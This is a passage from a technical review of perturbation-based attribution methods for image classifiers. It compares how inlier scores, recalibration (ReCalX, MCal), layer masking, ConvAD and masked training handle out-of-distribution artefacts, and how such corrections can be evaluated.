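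Multiplying by the inlier score breaks the pattern, but not by recovering anything about the classifier. With a constant probability, the RISE+ map becomes

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{a}{N \cdot \mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]} \sum_i s_i\, M_i(\lambda)$$

which is $a$ times the RISE map of the inlier score. Suppose the classifier gave 0.9 to all four copies of the two-region image. RISE would correctly score both regions 0.90. RISE+ would score the object 0.81 and the background 0.585, although hiding the object changed nothing in the classifier's output.

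The same mixing happens in every RISE+ map. If $\bar f$ and $\bar s$ are the averages over all the masked images, each product splits into three terms:

$$s_i f_i = \bar s\, f_i + \bar f\,(s_i - \bar s) + (f_i - \bar f)(s_i - \bar s)$$

The map is therefore $\bar s$ times the ordinary RISE map, plus $\bar f$ times a map of the inlier score, plus a term for how the classifier's output and the inlier score vary together. The higher the classifier's output stays under masking, the more the map reflects the network that computes the inlier score.

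That may still produce a useful-looking map, because a network trained on the same classes tends to respond to the same objects. It may even improve the Deletion score if the explained classifier also uses those objects. But the map can mislead if the classifier instead recognises horses by a photographer's watermark, for example. An auditor needs to find that watermark, and an inlier score that responds to horses shifts the map away from it.

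This also limits what the user study can show. The 39 participants preferred the new maps to the old ones. Each comparison used 10 images that the researchers had selected because the maps visibly differed. People can judge whether a map covers the object they would have looked at, but they can't see whether the classifier used that object. They could therefore prefer a map whose shape comes from a second network, even if it is less faithful to the classifier.

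There is a simpler remedy for uneven mask coverage. *Towards Better Explanations for Object Detection* (2023) explains object detectors with random masks and divides the weighted sum of the masks by a density map, which records how the masks were distributed over the pixels. The equivalent for RISE is

$$S(\lambda) = \frac{\sum_i f(x_i)\, M_i(\lambda)}{\sum_i M_i(\lambda)}$$

When the probability is constant, this gives every pixel the same score, as it should for a classifier that doesn't react to the masks. It requires no second network. Comparing this version with RISE+ would show how much of RISE+'s gain on the degraded maps depends on the inlier score.

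### Patches that gain from the correction

The formula for OCCLUSION+ can be rearranged to show what it adds to the ordinary score:

$$f(x) - s_P f(x_{\setminus P}) = \underbrace{\left[f(x) - f(x_{\setminus P})\right]}_{\text{ordinary score}} + \underbrace{(1 - s_P)\, f(x_{\setminus P})}_{\text{correction}}$$

For inlier scores between 0 and 1, the correction is never negative. For a given inlier score, it is largest when the class probability stays high, which means that it favours the patches that mattered least to the classifier. Here is an invented example for a photograph with an original probability of 0.90:

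| Hidden patch | Probability after hiding | Inlier score | Occlusion | OCCLUSION+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.88 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Part of the object | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Before the correction, the object patch scored 20 times as high as the background patch. Afterwards, the two scores were almost equal, because the background patch happened to look odd. An effect like this could explain the poorer localisation on VOC, though the localisation result alone can't confirm it.

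The correction also has the wrong sign for artefacts that lower the class probability. *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) gives a real example in which the network VGG19 classified a photograph of a bird as "ptarmigan" with a probability of 0.44. Replacing the bird with values drawn from a Gaussian distribution lowered the probability to 0.19, while replacing part of the background instead lowered it to 0.16. The paper attributes the larger drop to the image being OOD, not to the importance of the background.

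Ordinary occlusion gives the background a score of 0.28 and the bird 0.25. OCCLUSION+ can only raise both scores. For the bird to rank first, the image with the noisy background would need an inlier score at least 1.19 times (0.19/0.16) that of the image with the noisy bird, so the image with the more harmful artefact would have to look more familiar.

It might score higher, because the bird is still visible and the score measures similarity to known classes. The ranking would then be correct, but only because the detector responded to the bird rather than detecting the artefact.

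Qiu and colleagues describe the problem as overconfidence. Multiplying by a number below 1 helps when an artefact keeps the probability of "dog" too high, because it lowers that probability. But the black squares that make a classifier label a dog as a crossword puzzle, or a tumour scan as healthy, make the probability of the correct class too low, and multiplying lowers it further.

### What makes the inlier score fall

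A lower inlier score can mean that the fill looks strange or that the object is gone. If an inpainter replaces a dog with a realistic lawn, the image's features may still be far from every class centre, because ImageNet has no class for plain lawns. If the probability of "dog" falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and the inlier score is 0.5, the product is 0.15, which counts the missing dog twice because its removal lowered both numbers.

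This double counting is less harmful than discarding the image, because it makes the object look more important, while a filter can make it look irrelevant. But double counting makes the size of a score hard to interpret, and it can hide that an object mattered only a little to the classifier.

The opposite error, a high inlier score for an unnatural image, is also possible. In Agarwal and Nguyen's experiment, the classifier often labelled LIME's grey-masked copies "jigsaw puzzle" or "maze", both ImageNet classes with their own centres. A mask that makes a dog look like a jigsaw puzzle may move the image's features towards the jigsaw centre and so produce a high score. Measuring similarity only to the "dog" centre would prevent this, but the score would then depend even more directly on whether the dog is visible.

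Using a separate network adds further uncertainty, because two networks can respond very differently to the same masked image, as Carter and colleagues' two ResNet18s did. The scoring network may give a high inlier score to an image that is far out of distribution for the classifier being explained. However, using a separate network also prevents that classifier's overconfidence from directly raising the inlier score.

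### Weighting by an estimated density

Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, arrived at almost the same product from a different direction. Shapley values need a value $v(S)$ for every set of visible features $S$. If $x_S$ is the image with only those features visible and $p$ is the density of the training data, their method, JBshap (Joint Baseline Shapley), uses

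$$v(S) = f(x_S)\, p(x_S)$$

They prove that this is the only choice that satisfies a list of axioms. One axiom, meant to limit manipulation, requires that if two models satisfy $|f_1(x) - f_2(x)|\,p(x) \leq \varepsilon$ everywhere, their values differ by at most a fixed multiple of $\varepsilon$. The product meets this condition because the difference between the two values is $|f_1(x_S) - f_2(x_S)|\,p(x_S)$. A company therefore can't change the explanation much by altering its model only on inputs that almost never occur.

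Yeh and colleagues tested this on census data. They trained a network to predict income with a deliberate bias by sex, then fine-tuned it to reverse the bias when inputs were unrealistic. More than 99% of its predictions on test data stayed the same. The importance of "sex" fell sharply under ordinary Shapley values with a fixed baseline, but only slightly under JBshap. JBshap's resistance to this manipulation is an advantage over a confidence filter.

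To estimate the density, they train a detector to tell real inputs from masked ones. If the detector gives an image a probability $r$ of being real, the estimated density is proportional to $r/(1-r)$. An image with $r = 0.9$ then counts 81 times as much as one with $r = 0.1$. In the census experiment they restricted $r$ to the range from 0.01 to 0.99, so the weights can still differ by a factor of up to 9,801. The detector doesn't use class labels, so it should depend less on the presence of a known object than the inlier score does. But it is trained to spot the fill, and it may do this so well that nearly every masked image gets a very small weight.

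For images, they explained a ResNet-18 trained on 50 ImageNet classes and ran a deletion test on 50 examples. They measured the area under the curve for the classifier's output alone and for its product with the density (lower is better for both):

| Method | Output alone | Output × density |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values with a fixed baseline | 0.504 | 0.270 |
| JBshap | 0.549 | 0.207 |

As with RISE+ on VOC, the weighted method does better when the test includes the weight and worse when it doesn't. Yeh and colleagues suggest that JBshap highlights pixels that affect both the output and the density, while the ordinary version highlights those that affect only the output. Their axioms allow this. A feature is guaranteed to make no difference to the value only if neither the classifier nor the density depends on it, so a pixel that the classifier ignores can still get a score.

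### How much the weights contribute

The most informative comparison comes from outside image classification. *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies networks that classify graphs, such as molecules made of atoms and bonds. An explanation here is a small part of the graph that is supposed to account for the prediction. The paper's test, OAR, keeps that part fixed, randomly changes the rest many times and takes a weighted average of the predictions. If the average is close to the original prediction, the explanation counts as good.

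The weights come from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress a graph and rebuild it. A graph unlike the training data is harder to rebuild, so it gets a lower weight. The weights are used in a true weighted average, so an unfamiliar graph has less influence instead of counting as a low probability.

Fang and colleagues also tested a simplified version without the autoencoder, which gives all changed graphs equal weight but permits only small changes. They ranked six explanation methods with each test and compared the rankings with one based on known answers. The values are rank correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement:

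| Dataset | Removing the rest of the graph | Small changes, no weights | OAR, with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA3 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| TR3 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| MNIST-sp | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| MUTAG | 0.73 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

On average, the correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.88 without weights and to 0.97 with them, so the simplified version, which omits the weights, achieved about three quarters of the improvement. Graphs with the same number of changes tended to get similar weights, so the autoencoder's weights mostly reflected a number the experimenters already knew. Training the autoencoder took 93.7% of the running time on MNIST-sp. The researchers acknowledge that it moves the problem of trust to a second opaque network, and they recommend the simplified version.

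The comparison covers only six explanation methods, and its results for molecules with missing bonds may not carry over to photographs with grey patches. Still, it suggests that any weighting method for images should have to beat a control that uses unweighted masks hiding only a small area. If inlier scores mainly depend on how much area is hidden, a user could get most of their benefit without training a detector.

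### Adjusting the classifier's probabilities by hidden area

ReCalX, introduced by Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, needs no OOD score. It divides the classifier's logits by a temperature that depends on the fraction of the image hidden. To set the temperatures, they sort masks into bins by this fraction. For each bin, they make 10 masked copies of each of 200 validation images and choose the temperature that makes the predicted probabilities best fit the true labels. For example, with logits of 5, 3 and 1, a temperature of 2 lowers the top probability from 0.87 to 0.67.

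With hidden pixels set to zero, the largest calibration error across all masking levels fell from 0.418 to 0.013 for ResNet-50 and from 0.262 to 0.008 for a vision transformer. A single temperature fitted on intact images raised the transformer's error to 0.306. Unlike most of the other image classifiers, ResNet-50 was least reliable when little of the image was hidden, so a rule that always gives more weight to lightly masked images would not suit every network.

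LIME maps also became more stable under tiny changes to the photograph, with average sensitivity falling from 1.349 to 1.190 for ResNet-50 and from 1.498 to 1.155 for the transformer. This doesn't show that the maps became more accurate, and the test that comes closest to measuring accuracy used only tabular data. On a dataset about electricity prices, removing the three features that the recalibrated explanation ranked highest and retraining the model raised its loss by 33%, compared with 24% when the original explanation chose the features.

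Decker and colleagues also prove a bound on how far miscalibration can distort a single explanation, but it is too loose to be useful here. At 95% probability, the bound on the mean squared error per feature is at least 4.9. Two Shapley values for a class probability can differ by at most 2, so the squared error can never exceed 4 anyway.

ReCalX rescales the logits of the classifier being explained, so it doesn't introduce a second network's biases. But it doesn't assess masked images individually, so two masks that hide the same area get the same temperature, even if only one of them looks like a crossword. Dividing all the logits by the same number also leaves their order unchanged, so a masked image of a dog that the classifier labels "crossword puzzle" keeps that label.

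## Changing how the classifier handles missing regions

Removing the crossword label requires a different computation for the hidden region, a correction that can reorder the classes, or a classifier trained on masked images. If one of these works, a filter has fewer distorted predictions to catch.

### Masking and padding at every layer

Balasubramanian and Feizi designed layer masking for convolutional networks that are already trained. The network receives a mask along with the image and updates the mask at each layer to track which positions are hidden.

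The main difficulty is at the boundary, where a filter covers both visible and hidden positions. Discarding the filter's outputs there at every layer would soon shrink the visible area to nothing, while keeping them and treating the hidden positions as zero would produce false edges, like the bright line along the top of the zeroed square. Layer masking keeps the outputs but pads the hidden area before applying the filter. Each hidden position next to the boundary gets the average of its visible neighbours, the positions behind it get the average of those values, and so on until the padding is as wide as the filter.

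The filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour gave −0.55 next to a black patch. With padding, the hidden pixel gets a value close to its visible neighbour's, so the output is close to 0.

For a layer $g$ with $k \times k$ filters, an input $x$ and a mask $m$ that is 1 where the input is visible, the masked version is

$$g_m(x, m) = \bigl(g(\mathrm{Pad}_k(x, m)),\; \mathrm{MaxPool}_k(m)\bigr)$$

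The second part marks an output as visible if the filter covered at least one visible position. ResNets also add each block's input to its output, and a position stays visible after this addition only if it was visible in both. Just before the final layer, the network averages each feature over all positions. Layer masking divides this average by the fraction of positions that are visible, because hiding half of the positions would otherwise halve the features.

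Under these rules, layer masking fills in most of a small hidden square. In ResNet-50, an isolated 16×16 square corresponds to 4×4 positions at a quarter of the image's resolution, but only one of those 16 positions is still marked as hidden. The other 15 hold values computed partly from padding. For small squares, layer masking therefore works much like filling the gap from nearby visible pixels. It can continue a patch of fur, but it can't redraw a missing ear the way a generative model might.

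When Balasubramanian and Feizi removed a random half of the 16×16 squares this way, ResNet-50 still classified more than 70% of ImageNet images correctly. These are the averages over all fractions hidden, again for squares in random order:

| Treatment of the squares | Accuracy | Class entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 2.57 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 3.29 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 5.65 |

The highest possible entropy is about 6.9, so the predictions no longer collapse into a few classes such as "maze". With irregular Quickshift segments, which don't form a grid, the gain in accuracy over black was much smaller (0.395 to 0.551). This fits the idea that layer masking helps mainly by removing the grid pattern. Vision transformers were still more robust than ResNet-50 with layer masking.

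The case for a confidence filter weakens as the classifier gets better at handling missing regions. Once the maze-like predictions are gone, low-confidence images are more likely to be those where the object really is missing, and a filter would discard them.

With layer masking, the classifier also gets less information from the mask's outline. Its average accuracy was the lowest of the three treatments when the mask hid the main object, but the highest when the mask was broken up and rearranged.

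They then made LIME maps for 512 images with each treatment, hid the 20 highest-scoring segments in grey and measured the accuracy that remained. Lower is better. Alignment compares the map with the outline of the object, and higher is better. For 16×16 squares, they found:

| Treatment used to make the map | Accuracy after hiding 20 squares | Alignment with the object |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.701 | 0.020 |
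| Grey | 0.609 | 0.078 |
| Layer masking | 0.334 | 0.250 |

The accuracy column is fairly strong evidence for layer masking, because its maps did best even though the test hid squares in grey, which should have favoured the maps made with grey. Alignment with the object is weaker evidence.

### Switching off activations with ConvAD

Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, propose a similar addition to trained convolutional networks, called ConvAD. It computes the visible share $\Phi$ of the positions under each filter and updates the mask with a threshold $\tau$:

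$$M'[a,b] = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Phi[a,b] > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The method multiplies the layer's output by $M'$ before the next convolution to set the hidden positions to zero. It adds an extra masking step before and after operations that change the size of the output, such as pooling.

The threshold $\tau$ determines whether the boundary moves, and which way. Suppose everything to the right of a vertical line is hidden. A 3×3 filter centred on the last visible column covers six visible positions and three hidden ones, so $\Phi$ is 0.67. One column to the right, it is 0.33. With $\tau = 0$, both columns count as visible, and the hidden area loses a column at every such layer. With $\tau = 0.5$, the boundary stays where it is, and with $\tau = 0.7$, the visible area shrinks.

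Chanchal and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0 in all their tests. Under their pseudocode, this setting makes even a mask over the right half of the image shrink to nothing before the end of the third of ResNet-50's four stages, after which the network treats every position as visible.

The paper describes three situations in which the mask leaks:

- The filter covers both visible and hidden positions.
- The filter covers visible positions and the padding around the image.
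- The mask consists of many scattered holes, so that nearly every filter position overlaps one, and it is impossible to determine which outputs to switch off.

A higher threshold reduces the leaks but deletes some of the visible image. The first layer also leaks. The pseudocode runs the first convolution on the intact photograph and applies the mask afterwards, so with $\tau = 0$ a filter that overlaps the boundary still takes in some hidden pixels. In later layers, the hidden positions are zero, and ConvAD has no equivalent of neighbour padding. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that layer masking worked much better with neighbour padding than with zeros, so ConvAD may still produce false edges. Chanchal and colleagues compared ConvAD with ordinary fills but not with layer masking.

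They also prove that a network with ConvAD gives exactly the same output as the original on any image without a mask. This doesn't show that its output on masked images is free of artefacts, because blacking out pixels, which can cause artefacts, also leaves the output unchanged when the mask is empty.

### Raising the required confidence

The ConvAD experiment also varies how confident a classifier must be on a masked image. Chanchal and colleagues used ReX, a tool that ranks pixels by their estimated responsibility for the label and then looks for a small set that preserves the label, which resembles a sufficient subset. They required the set to keep at least 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 of the classifier's original confidence, where 0 means only the label has to stay the same.

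The networks were ResNet-50, RegNetY-12GF and EfficientNet-V2. For each network, ReX explained the classifications of 150 images from each of four datasets: ImageNet, a newer ImageNet test set, Caltech-256 and PASCAL-VOC. ReX ran once with ConvAD and once with each of four fill values (zero and the minimum, maximum and average pixel values).

To check the explanations, the experimenters pasted each one onto 100 plain coloured backgrounds and measured how often the network still gave the original label, a share they call robustness. They repeated the test with 100 photographs of other classes as backgrounds.

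ConvAD's explanations were usually the most robust, with a reported advantage of 30–40% over the best fill across all confidence levels. Results for Caltech-256 were more mixed at the lower levels. No fill was consistently best. Robustness was much lower on photographs for every method, and ConvAD reached only about 20% even at the 0.9 level.

Demanding more confidence therefore didn't close the gap between ConvAD and the fills. It didn't bring the fills together either, as the average size of the explanations for ResNet-50 on ImageNet shows:

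| Required share of the original confidence | Four fills, smallest to largest | ConvAD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9%–7.0% of the image | 7.1% |
| 0.1 | 4.0%–7.9% | 8.0% |
| 0.3 | 5.3%–10.6% | 11.3% |
| 0.5 | 6.9%–12.6% | 15.1% |
| 0.7 | 8.5%–16.1% | 18.3% |
| 0.9 | 11.0%–21.8% | 23.8% |

The table gives ranges because the paper's appendix seems to mix up the names of the fills in some columns. At every level, the largest explanations were roughly twice the size of the smallest, so to keep 90% of its original confidence, a network can need one ninth of the photograph with one fill and more than a fifth with another.

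The average confidence of the explanations was similar for all methods, although their robustness differed. A filter based only on confidence would therefore have done little to separate the more robust methods from the less robust ones.

The size of ConvAD's explanations also weakens the case for it. For RegNetY on Caltech-256 at the 0.9 level, they covered 26% of the image, compared with 6% to 8% for explanations made with the fills. A larger piece of the object should keep its classification more often when the background changes, whatever method selected it, so a fair comparison would use explanations of equal size.

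ConvAD may need more pixels partly because its pseudocode doesn't rescale the final average as layer masking does. Positions with little or no visible content could therefore dilute the features and lower the confidence, much as a high temperature does. ReX would then have to add more of the photograph to reach the required confidence.

Chanchal and colleagues found that the networks gave nearly equal probabilities to all classes on plain backgrounds, but Picard and colleagues found high confidence for most of their images made entirely of fill. Both results can be right, because the networks differed and Picard and colleagues' images were not all plain colours. Anyone setting a confidence threshold should first check how the classifier responds to the fill alone.

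### Correcting the shift in predicted classes

MCal leaves the network unchanged and corrects its logits. Sridhar and colleagues start by measuring how far masking shifts the predicted classes across a whole dataset. If $P_c$ is the share of intact images with the label $c$ and $Q_c$ the share of masked images with that label, the KL divergence between them is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_c P_c \ln \frac{P_c}{Q_c}$$

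The divergence is 0 when the share of scans given each label is the same before and after masking. Suppose a classifier gives each of four brain-scan labels to 25% of the intact scans. After masking, it labels 55% of the scans "no tumour" and gives each of the other three labels to 15%. The divergence is then 0.19, or 0.20 if the two sets of shares are swapped in the formula.

Temperature scaling can't reduce this number. Say a black patch leaves a scan with logits of 1.2 for "tumour" and 2.0 for "healthy". Dividing both by 2 gives 0.6 and 1.0, so "healthy" still has the higher logit, as it would at any positive temperature. If black patches typically add 1.5 to the "healthy" logit, the correction has to subtract 1.5 from that logit alone. "Healthy" then falls to 0.5, below the 1.2 for "tumour", and the label returns to "tumour".

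MCal learns such corrections as an affine function of the logits:

$$\tilde z = Wz + b$$

The offsets $b$ shift individual classes, and the matrix $W$ lets one class's logit influence another's. Sridhar and colleagues fit a separate $W$ and $b$ for each masking level, from 0 to 15/16 of the image hidden. The training target is the classifier's label for the intact image. With four classes, each level needs 20 numbers, and the fit takes a few seconds. The problem is convex, so it has no poor local solutions.

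They tested MCal on a vision transformer with black patches. The values are KL divergences, averaged over the masking levels, so lower is better:

| Method | Brain scans | Chest X-rays | Breast tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.118 | 0.170 | 0.187 |
| Fill with the mean colour | 0.151 | 0.097 | 0.420 |
| Keep hidden patches out of the attention layers | 0.140 | 0.150 | 0.154 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.116 | 0.165 | 0.186 |
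| Platt scaling (own scale and offset for each class) | 0.127 | 0.202 | 0.166 |
| Retraining on masked images | 0.0007 | 0.0267 | 0.0219 |
| MCal | 0.0074 | 0.0088 | 0.0043 |

As expected, temperature scaling changed almost nothing. MCal did better than retraining on two of the three datasets, but on the third, brain scans, the retrained model's divergence was about a tenth of MCal's. MCal had the advantage of a separate correction for each level. With one correction for all levels, it typically did worse than retraining.

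The attention row is surprising because dropping tokens reduced the bias further in the ImageNet experiments. Here, keeping the hidden patches out of the network barely helped, and on brain scans the divergence rose. This method uses no fill, so a fill can't have caused the remaining shift. The gaps themselves may have been out of distribution for the network, or the shift may partly reflect a real loss of evidence.

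Even an ideal classifier can have a high divergence. If 40% of the scans show no tumour, 20% show each of three kinds of tumour, and a mask hides everything informative, the best guess for every scan is "no tumour". The predicted classes then shift sharply, although the classifier has interpreted the evidence correctly. A low divergence doesn't rule out errors either. If masking changed 100 tumour labels to "no tumour" and 100 "no tumour" labels to the same mix of tumour labels, each class's share would stay the same.

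### Whether MCal hides lost evidence

One objection to MCal is that its training target is still "tumour" when a mask covers the tumour, because that was the label of the intact scan. If the correction always reached this target, hiding the tumour would appear to have no effect, and the tumour would get a score near zero.

However, MCal can't restore every original label, because it receives only the logits and the masking level. Suppose 100 masked scans produce the same logits, and the classifier labelled 60 of them "tumour" when they were intact. The output that minimises the training loss is then 0.6 for all 100. More generally, let $y_c(x)$ be 1 if the intact image $x$ gets the label $c$ and 0 otherwise. For randomly placed masks at a given level, the best possible correction is

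$$\mathbb{E}\left[y_c(x) \mid z(x_m)\right] = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\mathbb{E}\left[y_c(x) \mid x_{\text{visible}}\right] \,\Big|\, z(x_m)\Bigr]$$

The inner expectation is nearly the ideal prediction $v$ from the definition of the evidence effect, but it averages labels instead of probabilities. In the best case, MCal therefore moves the output towards the right value on average. If hiding tumours changes the logits in a recognisable way, the corrected output still reflects that they are missing.

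But an attribution map depends on differences between individual masks. Half of the 100 scans might have a hidden tumour and an ideal value of 0.3, while the other half have a visible tumour, misleading black patches and an ideal value of 0.9. MCal would give both groups 0.6, which would underestimate the importance of the hidden tumours and only partly remove the artefact from the other scans. An affine function may be too simple to reach even this average.

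The published evaluation of MCal doesn't settle whether the correction hides the loss of evidence. Sridhar and colleagues found that MCal maintained or improved accuracy on masked images, which suggests that the logits still held useful information. With MCal, LIME maps of selected brain scans gave less weight to patches at the border, where a tumour is unlikely. Sridhar and colleagues also report that removing the most important features affected the corrected models less, which they count as greater robustness, but a correction that hid the loss of evidence would produce the same result.

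A more direct check would compare masks over the tumour with masks of the same size elsewhere. After correction, masks over the tumour should still lower the predicted tumour probability more than the other masks do.

It is also unclear how well MCal would work on a problem like ImageNet, since the paper's image benchmarks are all medical. With 1,000 classes, $W$ and $b$ contain 1,001,000 parameters per masking level, and the paper warns of overfitting when there are many classes.

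### Correcting probabilities without reordering the classes

Decker and colleagues take the opposite position on the label. They want ReCalX to correct the probabilities without distorting the behaviour that the explanation is supposed to describe, so they require the corrected output to contain as much information about the true class as the original.

This requirement alone doesn't protect the label. Swapping "tumour" and "healthy" in every output would preserve all the information, since the swap can be reversed. ReCalX meets a stricter condition because it also preserves the order of the classes, but this means it doesn't correct the misdiagnosed brain scan.

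Their main theorem shows what it can repair. Let $v(S)$ be the amount by which the classifier's average loss falls when the regions in $S$ become visible, compared with hiding the whole image. For cross-entropy, the loss that classifiers usually minimise in training,

$$v(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_Y \,\|\, f_\emptyset) + I(f_S, Y) - \mathrm{CE}(f_S)$$

The first term measures how far the prediction for a completely masked image, $f_\emptyset$, is from the true class frequencies $P_Y$. If an all-black image gets a confident label, this term is large and every set of regions seems more useful, but their ranking doesn't change because the term is the same for every set. The second term, the mutual information, measures how much the prediction with only $S$ visible reveals about the true class $Y$. The third term is the calibration error under the mask.

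Calibration error can reverse the ranking of two regions. Suppose the prediction from one region carries 0.60 units of information with a calibration error of 0.30, and the prediction from another carries 0.50 units with an error of 0.05. Leaving out the first term, which both scores share, the regions score 0.30 and 0.45, so the less informative region ranks first. With perfect calibration, they would score 0.60 and 0.50, and the more informative region would rank first. The theorem applies to importance averaged over a dataset, so it doesn't guarantee a correct ranking in the map of a single photograph.

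Decker and colleagues also measured how much the fill matters. These are the largest calibration errors across masking levels on ImageNet, before any correction:

| Network | Hidden pixels set to zero | Hidden pixels blurred |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.418 | 0.416 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.071 |
| Vision transformer | 0.262 | 0.037 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.055 |

Blur removed most of the error for three networks but almost none for ResNet-50. After ReCalX, the largest error was 0.03 or less for every network with either fill. Blur leaves much of the hidden content recognisable, so a low error doesn't make it a good fill for an explanation.

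The choice between ReCalX and MCal depends on whether label changes caused by occlusion are part of the behaviour being studied. MCal would hide these changes from an auditor testing how the software reacts to black bars. ReCalX would leave them in a map meant to explain an intact scan.

### Training on masked images

Jain and colleagues' retrained ResNet-50 was far more stable under masking, but its training always hid half of the patches. *OASIC* found that a classifier tuned to one level of grey masking tended to do poorly at others. It therefore trains several classifiers at different levels, estimates how much of a new image is hidden, and picks the classifier trained at the closest level.

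This raised the accuracy score, averaged over levels of occlusion, by 6.36 points compared with training directly on occluded images and by 16.65 points compared with training on unoccluded images. The task was to tell 29 types of tank apart, with 205 training images and 41 test images, so the exact size of the gains is uncertain.

Explanation methods also use different amounts of masking, from one small patch in sliding-patch occlusion to every level in Deletion. Switching classifiers between levels, as *OASIC* does, would work poorly because the drop in probability from one level to the next would partly reflect the change of classifier. Training one classifier with a randomly chosen masking level for each image is safer.

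Training with masks doesn't remove every artefact. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested a ResNet-50 that had been trained with grey areas. It still seemed to use the mask's outline to identify sunglasses and megaliths, although its average accuracy under grey or black masks was at least as good as with layer masking. Grey masks worked best for pizzas and crates, which fill most of the picture and have outlines that reveal little.

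Some researchers build the mask into the classifier itself. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, train a ResNet-18 together with a second network that draws a mask $M$ for each image, with values between 0 and 1. The classifier then receives both the original image and the masked copy

$$x_{\text{masked}} = M \odot x + (1 - M) \odot N$$

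where $N$ is random noise with the same mean and standard deviation as the image. The training loss has five equally weighted parts. Two penalise wrong labels, one for each version of the image, and a third penalises differences between the features of the two versions. The others keep the mask smooth and push its values towards a target distribution, concentrated near 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.29. If the training meets that target, a little under a third of the image stays visible on average.

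Formby and colleagues report close to normal accuracy on five classification tasks. They interpret the mask as a causal explanation because the visible regions are sufficient for the prediction.

The design does not fully support that conclusion. The network that draws the mask has access to the whole image, so it can encode the class in the mask's shape, and the classifier can learn to use that shape because the two are trained together. Intermediate mask values also let through a faint copy of the hidden content. Finally, the mask explains the prediction for the masked copy, but the prediction for the original image can still depend on the background.

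Balasubramanian and Feizi object more generally that a retrained model is only a surrogate for the original. The two models can differ systematically, because training on images in which any region may be missing can lead a network to rely on several regions. If the original classifier recognised horses by a watermark, the retrained one may have learned to use their heads and legs as well. A map of the retrained classifier could then be accurate for that classifier but hide the fault an auditor was looking for in the original.

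The objection is no longer persuasive if a developer trains the classifier with masks from the beginning and then deploys it. Such training only slightly reduced the accuracy of Hase and colleagues' text models on ordinary inputs, and many developers would probably accept that. For a classifier already in use, layer masking is closer to the original because it keeps all the weights and changes nothing on intact images. But it still requires an assumption about what the network should compute when a region is missing, and the network's behaviour on intact images can't confirm it.

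## Testing whether a filter has improved the explanation

The usual scores for attribution maps are a poor way to judge a filter, because they also run the classifier on masked images. In the invented dog photograph, hiding the head lowered the probability of "dog" to 0.20, but hiding a corner created a crossword-like artefact that lowered it to 0.10, so ordinary occlusion ranks the corner first. Deletion hides regions in the order the map ranks them. If it uses the same fill, the probability falls to 0.10 after one step and the map gets a good score. A filter that correctly discarded the image with the hidden corner would rank the head first, but the probability would then fall only to 0.20 after one step, and the better map would get a worse score. Deletion+ doesn't solve this, because it uses the same inlier score as the maps it evaluates.

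Comparing the map with a box around the object avoids masked images, but the classifier may be using something other than the object. In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) trained a linear classifier on handwritten digits and changed its weights for one corner pixel, which raised the scores of all classes equally. The predictions stayed the same, but the corner pixel now had the highest attribution. The share of images whose top pixel lay inside the digit's box fell from 100% to 0%, although the attributions still described each class score exactly.

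### Random masks as a control

A simple control is to hide the same number of pixels at random, which should harm the classifier's prediction less than hiding the pixels that a good map ranks highest.

Wang and Wang tried this with pixel flipping, a test like Deletion, on VGG-16 and ImageNet photographs. At first, hiding random pixels lowered the class score faster than hiding the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest. Three gradient-based methods that, like random selection, pick out isolated pixels did better than the methods whose top pixels form solid areas.

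They then combined the two kinds of mask by hiding a random $n$ of the $N$ pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest. On average, a share $n/N$ of the hidden pixels are among Grad-CAM's top $n$. With $n$ = 9,000 and $N$ = 12,000, that is three quarters, and the rest rank lower. Yet the combined masks lowered the score faster than hiding pixels in Grad-CAM's order or in a fully random one. Their advantage was largest when about half of the $N$ pixels were hidden, and it disappeared as the holes merged into a solid area. Lost evidence doesn't easily explain this pattern, because a pixel's visible neighbours reveal much of what it contained.

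These controls match the number of hidden pixels but not their arrangement. Wang and Wang acknowledge that they could not change any one of the pixels' location, isolation and number without affecting the other two.

A stricter control keeps the exact shape of the mask and moves it to random positions in the same photograph. If $m$ is the original mask and $m'$ a moved copy, the corrected drop is

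$$\left[f(x) - f(x_m)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{m'}\left[f(x) - f(x_{m'})\right] = \mathbb{E}_{m'}\left[f(x_{m'})\right] - f(x_m)$$

Suppose an unfiltered map selects scattered squares, and hiding them lowers the probability of "dog" by 0.60. A filtered map selects one block, and hiding it lowers the probability by 0.50. Suppose also that hiding the same squares in other positions lowers the probability by 0.35 on average, and hiding the block elsewhere lowers it by only 0.10. Subtracting these averages gives corrected drops of 0.25 for the unfiltered map and 0.40 for the filtered map, so the correction favours the filtered map even though its original drop was smaller.

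This correction works only if the artefact is about equally strong wherever the mask is placed. A black block doesn't produce equally strong artefacts on a white dog and a dark lawn. Repeating the test with a light fill would help reveal this difference.

### Separating the order of deletion from the fill

Blücher and colleagues use a random order as a reference point in their symmetric relevance gain. Let $A_{\text{most}}$ be the area under the probability curve when the most important regions disappear first, $A_{\text{least}}$ the area when the least important ones do, and $A_{\text{random}}$ the average area for random orders. The measure adds the map's advantage over chance in both directions:

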